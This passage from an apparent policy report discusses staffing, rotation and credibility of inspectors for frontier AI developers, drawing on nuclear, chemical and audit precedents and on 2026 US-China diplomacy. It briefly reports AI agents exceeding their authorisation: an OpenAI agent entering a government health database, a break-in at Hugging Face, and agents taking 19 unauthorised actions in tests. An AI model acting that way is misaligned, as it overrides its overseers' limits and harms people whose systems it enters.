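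Governments that wanted the organisation to have no career staff have repeatedly voted to bring people back, which suggests that they missed the expertise. These decisions do not measure whether inspections got worse when experienced people left. The governments' dispute also shows that limits on how long individuals serve can conflict with rotation among nationalities. Keeping an expert for longer helps the inspectorate retain knowledge but delays another nationality's turn.

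Rehiring also risks conflicts of interest, and the risk would be greater in AI. A chemist who returns after three years may have spent them in a government laboratory, whereas an AI expert would probably have spent them at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. If an inspectorate has few candidates, it may be enough to keep returning inspectors away from their recent employer and its closest competitors until the cooling-off period ends.

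### What studies of rotation have found

Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied a rotation between agencies in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Because the schedule, not the bank's condition, determined who examined it, the researchers could fairly compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often, and their leniency was associated with more bank failures.

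The difference came partly from the weight each agency gave the local economy and partly from resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banks. For an AI inspectorate, this suggests that changing which agency employs the inspector may matter more than replacing one inspector with another from the same agency. It also suggests that alternation has a weakness, because a lenient successor can undo a strict predecessor's work.

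Some of the benefit of rotation may come before anyone moves. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), by Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, draws on the internal records of a bank in Argentina that routinely reassigned its loan officers, usually after about three years with a borrower. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news. They apparently preferred to admit a problem themselves rather than have a successor discover it.

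*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), by Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, found a similar pattern in China, where auditors corrected companies' profit figures more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The study used unusual data showing profits before and after these corrections. Corrections are a better sign of audit quality than most because they show an auditor changing the client's figures, although a nervous new partner might also demand some unnecessary ones.

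The American evidence on audit partners is less encouraging. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used confidential data from the US audit regulator for *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021). On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. New partners' teams worked more hours for lower fees, so audit firms were paying for the changeover. Five years may be too short for much harm to develop, or the rest of the team may pass its outlook on to the new partner. The study provides little evidence about what would have happened after ten years.

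Other studies have found problems after a change of auditor. Barri Litt and colleagues found in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014) that American companies' accounts were of lower quality in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy studied changes of the whole firm in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004). They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years with an audit firm, and found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. Some of those companies may have changed auditors because they were already in trouble, so the new firm's unfamiliarity with them may not explain the whole pattern.

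Factory inspections, by contrast, provide some evidence for rotation. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers around the world and found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The researchers did not assign auditors at random, but the result is consistent with the concern that familiarity makes people less critical.

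None of these groups closely resembles embedded inspectors, since the audit partners see a client for part of the year and the factory auditors visit for a few days. Still, the studies suggest that a new person catches some things the previous one had accepted, but misses others for lack of knowledge. They also suggest that people report more honestly when they know a successor will check their work. Limiting tours to a short period achieves little without that check, as Gujarat's old audit rules showed.

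### How long should a tour last?

The following example is invented. Its numbers come from no study, but it shows how learning and loss of candour pull against each other. Let an inspector's usefulness after t months be

u(t) = (1 − e^(−t/L)) × e^(−t/C).

The first factor is knowledge, which starts at zero and approaches one. L is the learning time, after which the inspector has 63% of full knowledge. The second factor is candour, which starts at one and fades. After C months, 37% of it is left. Usefulness is highest when

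t = L × ln(1 + C/L).

If L is 6 months and C is 36, usefulness peaks at 6 × ln 7, or just under 12 months. Replacing the inspector then would be a mistake, because the successor would start from zero. To get the highest average usefulness over the whole tour, the inspectorate should keep an inspector until usefulness has fallen to the average for the tour so far. This happens after about 23 months, at about 0.52.

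| Length of tour | Average usefulness if L = 6 | Average usefulness if L = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 24 months | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 36 months | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 60 months | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 120 months | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When learning takes 12 months, the best tour is about 31 months, but its average is only about 0.39. Lengthening the tour by eight months makes up for little of the loss from slow learning. An inspectorate would gain much more by halving the learning time through better training, good written records and a requirement that the developer explain its systems to new inspectors.

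With a learning time of six months, any tour between 18 and 30 months gives an average of about 0.51 or 0.52, so the exact length matters little within that range. A tour of five years, the longest period that *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends for a supervisor at one company, gives 0.40.

In this model, ten years would be the best tour only if candour took about 94 years to fade, or 44 years with the slower learning. The NRC may believe that its inspectors' candour hardly fades. More probably, it worries about empty posts, which the model leaves out. If every departure left a post vacant for six months, the best tour with a six-month learning time would rise from 23 months to about 31, and the average, including the vacancy, would fall to 0.42. Recruitment problems therefore justify somewhat longer tours, but only severe ones would justify ten years.

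Nobody has measured L or C for people who inspect AI developers. Candour also may not fade smoothly. It could drop suddenly when a developer offers the inspector a job, or grow as the inspector becomes confident enough to challenge senior engineers. An inspectorate could estimate L and C by planting false entries in the records and comparing how often new and long-serving inspectors notice and report them.

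### Replacing one inspector at a time

Suppose a team of six serves 24-month tours. If all six leave together, their successors' average usefulness in the model is zero on the first day, only 0.15 after a month, and 0.62 after a year. A developer with something to hide would know to act soon after the handover.

If one inspector leaves every four months instead, the six will have served 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months on the day of a change. Their average usefulness is 0.47 that day and rises to 0.55 just before the next change. The long-run average is 0.52 with either arrangement, so staggering does not make the team more useful overall, but it avoids a period when all six inspectors are unfamiliar with the developer.

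Replacing only some of the inspectors at a time also preserves the team's memory of past events. If a developer claims it switched off a monitor ten months ago for routine maintenance, three of the six inspectors were there and can say whether anybody mentioned maintenance at the time. A completely new team would have only the files, which might record the outage but not the odd conversation that followed.

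An overlap helps the departing inspector pass this on. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a target of about three months at nuclear fuel facilities. At reactors, the agency may now send a successor up to 12 months early. The limit for a senior resident's successor had been six months under NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025). Three-month overlaps would be cheap for a team of six with two-year tours, requiring an average of 0.75 of an extra inspector.

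But the departing inspector may also pass on assumptions, such as that a certain alarm means nothing or that a certain manager is always honest. Newcomers should therefore spend their first two weeks, before the handover begins, repeating some of their predecessor's checks and writing down what surprises them. Every inspector would then have reason to expect scrutiny, as the Argentine loan officers did.

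### Rotation among competing developers

An AI inspectorate with 20 inspectors at each of six developers, as in the funding example, would employ 120 inspectors. The NRC had about as many resident inspectors, 119, when it compared itself with other agencies. It recruits from a much larger profession and does not have to compete with frontier developers' salaries, but it still struggles to fill its posts. In 2025 the commissioners told the agency to accept applicants from the general physical sciences as well as engineers, and to let inspectors at the end of a tour work from home for up to three years so that they don't have to move.

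An AI inspectorate would have to rotate most of its inspectors to other posts within the organisation rather than lose them after each tour. It would need 60 recruits a year if inspectors left every two years, but only about 17 if they changed posts and served seven years in total.

Inspectors can rotate among only a few developers. With six developers and two-year tours, an inspector could be away from the first company for ten years before returning. With three developers, the gap would be four years, which just meets the NRC's minimum for a return to the same plant. With two, it would be only two years. AI researchers also change employers often, so rotation may not separate inspectors from the friends they have made. An inspector who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may find some of those friends already working there.

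Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, on a cycle that Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at 6 to 24 months. If an inspector's knowledge in the invented example also went stale over 18 months, even someone who stayed forever would never have more than 75% of full knowledge. The best tour would shorten from 23 months to about 20, because long service would bring less advantage. Some knowledge lasts longer, however. Knowing who really approves training runs and which logs are unreliable may stay useful long after the models have changed.

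Stale knowledge is a bigger problem for people who have left. A former inspector who returns after two years may have to relearn much of the technical work. The OPCW's normal three-year break would be far too long here, unless the person spent it doing related work outside the frontier developers.

The hardest problem is that inspectors carry what they know from one competitor to another and may leak it without meaning to. An inspector who has watched one developer spend four months on a method that failed, and then sees a competitor's engineer start on the same method, may reveal that the method failed by asking a question or looking surprised. Staff at the second company would have good reason to watch for such signs. The NRC's practice of having inspectors spend a week at another site each year would create the same risk.

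A gap between postings would help, but it is expensive. With a six-month gap after each two-year tour, the inspectorate would need 150 people to keep 120 posts filled. At $500,000 each, the extra 30 would cost $15 million a year. Only the fastest-changing secrets would be obsolete after six months. A two-year gap would be safer, but would require 240 people, twice the number of posts.

The inspectorate could reduce this cost by rotating inspectors according to what they see. Those who count chips and read power meters learn little about training methods, so they could move freely between companies. They could also stay somewhat longer at each one, because a second team can repeat their measurements and reveal any loss of candour. Inspectors who read training code and interview researchers would spend about two years with one developer, then a year or two at headquarters before joining another.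 At headquarters they could train newcomers, revise the rules or recheck chip counts. This arrangement would still need more staff than sending people straight from one developer to the next.

Rotation also increases the number of people who have seen a developer's secrets. Over ten years, filling six posts takes 30 people with two-year tours but six with ten-year tours. If the inspectors are a rival state's officials, each replacement is another nominee whom the host state may refuse and another expert who will eventually go home. Rivals might therefore agree on tours of about 30 months, which in the invented example are almost as good as 23-month tours and would require 24 people instead of 31.

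## Why states would or would not believe the inspectors

An inspectorate that chooses, pays and rotates its staff well can still fail if the government that most doubts the developer does not believe the report. A Chinese minister who reads that an American company has kept its promises will probably first want to know who wrote the report.

### Moving trust from the rival to the inspector

The difficulty follows from a short argument.

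1. Neither government takes the other's word that its developers are complying.
2. Inspectors supply evidence about what the developers are actually doing.
3. Such evidence changes a government's mind only if the government thinks the inspectors are honest and able to find a violation.
4. A government therefore benefits from inspection only if it trusts the inspectors.

If this is right, inspection requires states to trust the inspectors instead of their rivals. That could be a large improvement, because a government can have a say in who the inspectors are, who pays them and who repeats their measurements, whereas it cannot choose its rival's leaders.

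The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because some evidence does not depend much on who supplies it. Anyone can recalculate a hash or check a mathematical proof. The hardware firm Amodo argues that verification technology would let the United States and China slow AI development without naively trusting each other. But someone still has to vouch that the equipment computing the hashes is reliable and that its maker did not build in a way to cheat. Better technology would leave less for people to vouch for, and would shift the remaining trust towards whoever designs and installs the equipment.

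Trust is also a matter of degree. A government may think that its rival will probably comply and that the inspectors are probably honest, without being sure of either.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a state thinks its rival is 70% likely to comply with an agreement. Inspectors catch violations 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. They report finding no violations.

There are two ways this could happen. The rival may have complied, which had a probability of 0.70. Or it may have broken the agreement and escaped detection, which had a probability of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The chance that it complied is now

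0.70 / (0.70 + 0.06) ≈ 92%.

Now suppose the state thinks there is an even chance that the host has captured the inspectors, in which case they will report "clean" whatever they see. If the rival is cheating, honest inspectors miss it 20% of the time and captured ones always stay silent, so the chance of a clean report is 60%. The same report then gives

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 80%.

Inspectors who were certainly honest but caught only 40% of violations would also leave the state 80% confident, so doubts about honesty and doubts about ability can weaken a single report equally. Their effects differ over several reports. If a violation continues for three months and the inspectors get a fresh chance to find it each month, three clean reports from the honest but weak inspectors raise the state's confidence to about 92%. Three from the possibly captured inspectors raise it to only 82%,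 and a hundred more would add almost nothing.

Clean reports even make the state more suspicious that the inspectors are captured. In this example, the first clean report raises its estimate of the probability of capture from 50% to 57%, because captured inspectors always issue clean reports and honest ones sometimes do not.

If the state needs to be 90% sure of its rival's compliance to stay in the agreement, it can tolerate at most a 7% chance of capture. An inspectorate that has lost a government's confidence would therefore gain little by inspecting more often. It would do better to let a second team recheck its work, or to show that its inspectors report secretly planted violations. One such report would prove in the model that the inspectors were not captured, but it would be weaker evidence in practice, since inspectors might expose a small planted breach and still keep quiet about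 a large real one.

### Sending your own people

Party-on-party inspection seems to escape the argument, because each government hears from its own employees, as Washington did from Votkinsk.

Using its own people as inspectors solves most of the problem of honesty for the inspecting state. Its leaders can vet the inspectors, question them at home and punish them for lying, so the leaders might well reach the 92% in the example. However, the host's intelligence service may bribe or blackmail an inspector, and an inspector who hopes for promotion may report what officials at home want to hear. Trusting the inspectors also doesn't make them better at finding a hidden training run.

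Other states have no inspectors of their own at the developer. Suppose a third state, such as Brazil, thinks there is a 50% chance that American inspectors in China would report a violation regardless of the evidence. The table compares this suspicion with the fear of capture, using the same numbers as before.

| What the third state suspects | Chance of compliance after a clean report | Chance of compliance after a reported violation |
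|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it thinks the inspectors are honest | 92% | 0% |
| An even chance that the host has captured them | 80% | 0% |
| An even chance that they would accuse the host regardless | 92% | 56% |

An accusation from the rival lowers Brazil's estimate only from 70% to 56%. However, a clean report from the rival is as convincing as one from inspectors known to be honest, because inspectors determined to accuse China would not have written it. Third states could therefore put a lot of weight on a report from American inspectors that cleared a Chinese developer, and much less on one that accused it. If the inspectors came from a treaty body that a host might have captured, third states could put more weight on an accusation than on a clean report.

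The United States and China might have a private understanding to overlook each other's breaches because both want to keep developing AI. Their reports of no breaches would then be weak evidence of compliance.

A third state could try to check compliance itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes between methods that need little or no access from the suspected state, such as satellite images and intelligence, and those that need its approval or rules about the chips. Few countries have spies inside Chinese or American developers, or good satellites. Most would depend on what China and the United States chose to share, which is a reason for an agreement to give every member the underlying hashes and measurements as well as the verdict.

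The host also has to trust that the inspectors are collecting evidence about the agreement and nothing else. The United Nations failed to convince Iraq of this, partly because Iraq was right that inspectors were collecting other information.

### Spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The commission also relied on governments for intelligence, because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment.

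In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM as cover for about three years. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories sent their pictures to Baghdad through relay stations. Some of the technicians who installed and maintained the system worked for American intelligence. According to Gellman, they hid antennas in the relay stations, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications.

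UNSCOM also ran a listening operation, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq moved forbidden material before inspectors arrived. The organisations that hid the material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so intercepted conversations that helped inspectors find documents could also help an air force find him. American officials said they supported UNSCOM in order to defeat Iraqi concealment. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, targeting some of those security organisations among others, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

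For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, while it lied to them about its biological weapons. Iraq used the accusation as an excuse to obstruct inspections, but it was also partly true. Other governments could not easily tell how much of it to believe.

In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but did not want his inspectors to supply any in return. The inspectors made about 700 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though some of their questions were still unanswered. The reforms had made them more independent, but this did not persuade the United States, which had already made up its mind and invaded with its allies. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles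 years before.

The relay stations are the most worrying part of the story for AI, because the devices that inspectors might attach to a data centre's cables to hash its traffic could also copy some of it. The host would need the right to examine the equipment thoroughly before anyone installed it. The inspecting side could, for example, bring ten identical devices and let the host choose which to install and which to take apart.

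### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

Iran's dispute with the IAEA is about what happens to a country after inspectors report on it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in, bombing nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of having prepared the way for the attack. Grossi replied that nothing in the agency's report justified an attack.

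Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites since. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, so by mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks. Inspectors were due to make their first visit to a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

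The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran answered in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, but remained committed to resuming them when conditions allowed. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential.

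*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The IAEA has suggested gradual technical steps and did inspect the Bushehr power plant in September.

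A country has good reason to keep the location of its surviving uranium secret when that information could be used to target the next attack, but a country secretly building a weapon would give the same reason.

Threats therefore make a refusal weaker evidence of cheating. In the earlier example, a state thinks its rival is 70% likely to comply. Suppose a cheating rival would always refuse inspectors. If an honest rival would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal lowers the chance of compliance to about 10%. If an honest rival under threat of attack would refuse half the time, a refusal lowers it only to about 54%.

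The online discussion of Choussat and Khoja's proposal included the suggestion that a refusal to open classified AI sites would justify sabotage. Inspectors who count chips also produce a list of the data centres worth attacking. A state that expects an unfavourable report to lead to sabotage has a reason to keep inspectors out even when it is complying. An agreement would need to specify what its members may do after a refusal, and would probably need to forbid attacks on any site that inspectors are watching.

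### Who may refuse an inspector

Almost every inspection agreement gives the host state some protection against spies by letting it accept or refuse each named inspector, a procedure called designation. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the director general sends the state a person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can refuse, or accept and later withdraw its acceptance. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board.

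A state that can reject individual inspectors can remove the people most likely to catch it breaking the rules. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this had removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, and acknowledged that the rules formally allowed it. Because Iran had not expelled the agency, it could still say that inspections were continuing.

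In November 1997 Iraq tried to select inspectors by nationality, expelling UNSCOM's American members. The commission's chairman withdrew most of the others as well, so that Iraq could not decide who was on the team. This left Iraq with almost no inspectors until they returned about a week later, after Russia had mediated.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a state's power to refuse inspectors somewhat more than the IAEA's standard agreement does. A state that does not object to an inspector within 30 days has accepted that person. Once the state has been told of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team.

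A host could abuse its right to refuse inspectors more easily in AI because few people can do the most difficult work. Suppose a treaty body proposes 40 inspectors, of whom eight can read training code well enough to spot a forbidden method. If the host may refuse 20% of the list, it could refuse all eight. The limit would have to apply separately to each speciality, so that the host could refuse, say, only two of the eight.

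The host will often have a plausible objection to an inspector. Most people who can read frontier training code have worked for a frontier developer, and OpenAI could reasonably object to someone who had just left Anthropic. If the parties inspect each other, an American official may suspect that any Chinese expert has ties to Chinese intelligence. The agreement could require a reason for each refusal and have a small panel review it in confidence. It could also require the host to accept a replacement with the same skills before the refused inspector leaves. These rules would make a pattern of refusals visible to the other states, although a determined state could still obstruct inspections.

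### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

No government has yet had to decide whom to admit, because none has agreed to AI inspections. The UN Security Council took up a related subject on 23 September 2026, when France convened its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the events that led to it, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

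The invited speakers were more interested in verification than most of the governments were. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems for states to use, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common testing standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

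The United States rejected anything like a global authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

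*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, summarises what the other permanent members said. France urged states to write rules together within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI. Russia wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. China called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.

Britain offered an alternative that would not need a new global structure. Its foreign secretary said governments must make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. Britain already has a national body, the AI Security Institute, that tests frontier models. In August it reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests.

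Dong (2026), a Chinese academic at Tsinghua University, opens *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* with the result from this British report. That is a small sign that a third country's testers can be credible in China. But the result was bad news about American companies from an American ally, which had little reason to invent it. Chinese readers would probably be slower to accept a British report that cleared the same companies.

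An inspectorate would be most useful for the checks that the British approach cannot provide. A national institute can test the models that companies give it and share the results with other governments, but it cannot enter a Chinese data centre, and Britain has no way to make an American developer show its job logs to Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China will also talk to the United States directly (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S*, 2026). He did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers. China gives up little by supporting the UN in general while the United States opposes any global body, so the statement is weak evidence of what China would accept if the United States dropped its opposition.

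The direct talks have moved faster.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing, and new government talks on AI are among the main results |
| September | Officials hold the first AI dialogue, as part of the trade negotiations |
| Late September | The leaders meet in Washington and agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November | The leaders meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans must be involved in major military decisions |
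| Mid-December | The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

China's commerce ministry said that the September US-China dialogue on AI took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can exchange papers on testing, but they do not normally negotiate access to secret sites. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, talent and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety open to suspicion about intent, access and verification.

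The incident channel is the most concrete result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

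A warning through this channel might be quite believable even between rivals, because a government that admits it has lost control of a model embarrasses itself and its companies, and is unlikely to invent the story. When a government reports nothing, the other side learns almost nothing, since there may have been no incident or somebody may have decided not to mention one. Inspectors would be useful because they could make the lack of a warning better evidence that no incident occurred.

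In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had recommended a similar exchange in July, especially on how to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Sharing methods requires little trust because each side can check whether a method works on its own models. It could also help prepare for inspectors, who will need tests that both governments accept.

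The agreement between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen is a rule about behaviour and would be very hard to verify. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described it as a promise that AI will not be autonomous in major military actions. To confirm that a person made a decision, inspectors would need to see inside the command systems that both armed forces guard most closely. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons, and consider large data centres a much more promising place to start. The two governments have so far made no promise about training runs, where verification might work.

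Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States objects to a global authority, but the administration has been willing to make bilateral deals. This slightly favours having the parties inspect each other over having a treaty body inspect them, at least while Trump is president.

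### What researchers from both countries accept

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) jointly with the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. The researchers agree that verification could make each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments, and so allow the two to cooperate on more risks. They also agree that negotiators must first turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims.

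The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and treats them as complementary. An embedded inspectorate would fit best with the oversight-based approach. Cryptographic proofs and monitoring equipment in data centres could reduce how much the inspectors have to see and how much others have to take their word for.

Shih and colleagues emphasize research and development that both countries can trust, which is a sensible response to the problem of the hidden antennas. If American and Chinese engineers design a monitoring device together, and each side can examine every part, neither has to accept a finished device from the other. But joint work takes years, so it would have to begin well before anyone needed the device. American restrictions on chip technology could also limit what the engineers were allowed to discuss.

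The joint paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. The authors do not speak for their governments, and they endorsed research on verification, not foreign inspectors at Anthropic or DeepSeek. Still, their agreement suggests that the basic reasoning makes sense to experts on both sides, which negotiators would otherwise have to establish themselves.

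### Whether shared danger is enough

Some advocates think fear of AI itself could lead the United States and China to cooperate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued before the September summit that time is the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control, and that the two countries could gain more of it by acting together. An AI system that escapes its developer's control might harm both countries, so each would benefit if the other were more careful.

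An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, applies this to a specific agreement. Each of the two countries would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The essay says both would plausibly want this if they expect AI development to continue, if neither thinks a small, temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and if the drawbacks of an emergency race to catch up after a nasty surprise would outweigh the benefit of keeping their own work secret.

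A large enough lead in frontier AI might give one country a decisive and permanent advantage. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to cheat and would expect its rival to have the same one.

The earlier numbers help to show how much this matters. Let B be what a state gains if both sides keep to the agreement, and L what it loses if it complies while its rival secretly cheats, both compared with having no agreement. If p is the chance that the rival complies, the agreement is worth joining when

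p × B > (1 − p) × L.

With no inspectors and a 70% chance that its rival will comply, a state should join only if the loss from falling behind is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of mutual restraint. A clean report from inspectors who may be captured raises that limit to about 3.9 times, and one from inspectors the state fully trusts raises it to about 11.7 times. Trustworthy inspectors therefore make many agreements possible that would otherwise be too risky. But if a government thinks the loss would be a hundred times the benefit, it needs to be 99% sure that its rival is complying, and no inspectorate described so far could provide that much assurance.

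Shared danger can change all three quantities. It increases B, because restraint prevents a disaster. It may reduce L, because a rival that secretly builds a system it cannot control does not gain a monopoly from it. It also increases p, because a rival that fears its own creation has less reason to cheat. Martin and Kelly's argument that restraint is rational for both countries depends on assumptions like these.

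All of this works only if each side's leaders believe in the danger and believe that the other side's leaders do too. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and "not rein it in". Bessent, after returning from Shenzhen, called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both were speaking publicly during a negotiation, so they may have overstated the administration's confidence, but a Chinese official estimating whether Washington would keep to a limit would still have to take their statements seriously.

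The danger could also be real but not shared equally. If American developers are ahead, a joint slowdown preserves their lead, and China may see the warning about uncontrollable AI as an excuse to keep it in second place. If the United States thinks it is about to win, it may believe any delay helps China. Agreement would be easier if the two were roughly level, but each would need reliable information about the other's progress to know that they were. Inspectors could supply that information only after both sides had agreed to let them in. A limited exchange of visits, with a few inspectors from each country at one declared data centre, would give both governments some experience of each other's honesty while keeping the harm tolerable if it went wrong.

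## Whether the public would believe the inspectors

An inspectorate would need the tolerance of voters as well as ministers. Ministers can question their own country's inspectors and read the secret parts of a report, but voters cannot. The US Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and a later president could abandon an agreement that voters resented.

### Trust and legitimacy

Trusting inspectors means expecting them to act well, while regarding them as legitimate means accepting their right to decide, even when they decide badly. Someone might trust foreign inspectors to count chips honestly but still deny that any foreigner should be able to halt a training run in Texas. Someone else might doubt the inspectors' competence but accept an order to halt because Congress had agreed to the procedure, much as people obey a court ruling they think is wrong.

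The public has to rely on trust or legitimacy because it cannot see the evidence. An inspectorate would withhold much of what it knew, as METR had to in its redacted report on Anthropic, so readers could not check whether the conclusion followed. Trust matters more when inspectors report no problems, because such a report is useful only if people believe it. An order to stop work depends more on legitimacy, since people can accept the order without being convinced that it was necessary.

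Surveys rarely separate trust in an institution from a favourable view of it. Vision of Humanity's *Is public trust in the UN falling* points out that pollsters ask about trust, confidence or favourable views, and that people can interpret each differently. Someone with a favourable opinion of the United Nations may just like its food aid.

### Opinions of the UN, the WHO and the IAEA

In the newest large survey, conducted between February and May 2026, interviewers asked 45,658 adults in 37 countries whether their opinion of the UN was very favourable, somewhat favourable, somewhat unfavourable or very unfavourable (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports a median of 55% favourable and 37% unfavourable.

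The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, is very close to the median at 54%. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is at 65%. Other countries range from 74% in Sweden to 18% in Israel, with Japan at 36%, so countries that host frontier developers do not seem to have an unusually low opinion of the UN. But the survey left out China, the other country that matters most.

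A survey for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) did include China. The polling company Focaldata questioned 36,405 adults in 34 countries in August and September 2025. Across all the countries, 58% had a great deal of trust or some trust in the UN, and 60% in the World Health Organization (WHO). In China, 68% agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on some national interests, compared with 61% in the United States and 55% overall.

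This support looks weaker when people have to choose. Of all respondents, 46% said their country should pursue its own interests even when others disagree, while 44% said it should compromise. Chinese respondents may also be guarded with pollsters, so the seven-point difference between China and the United States means little.

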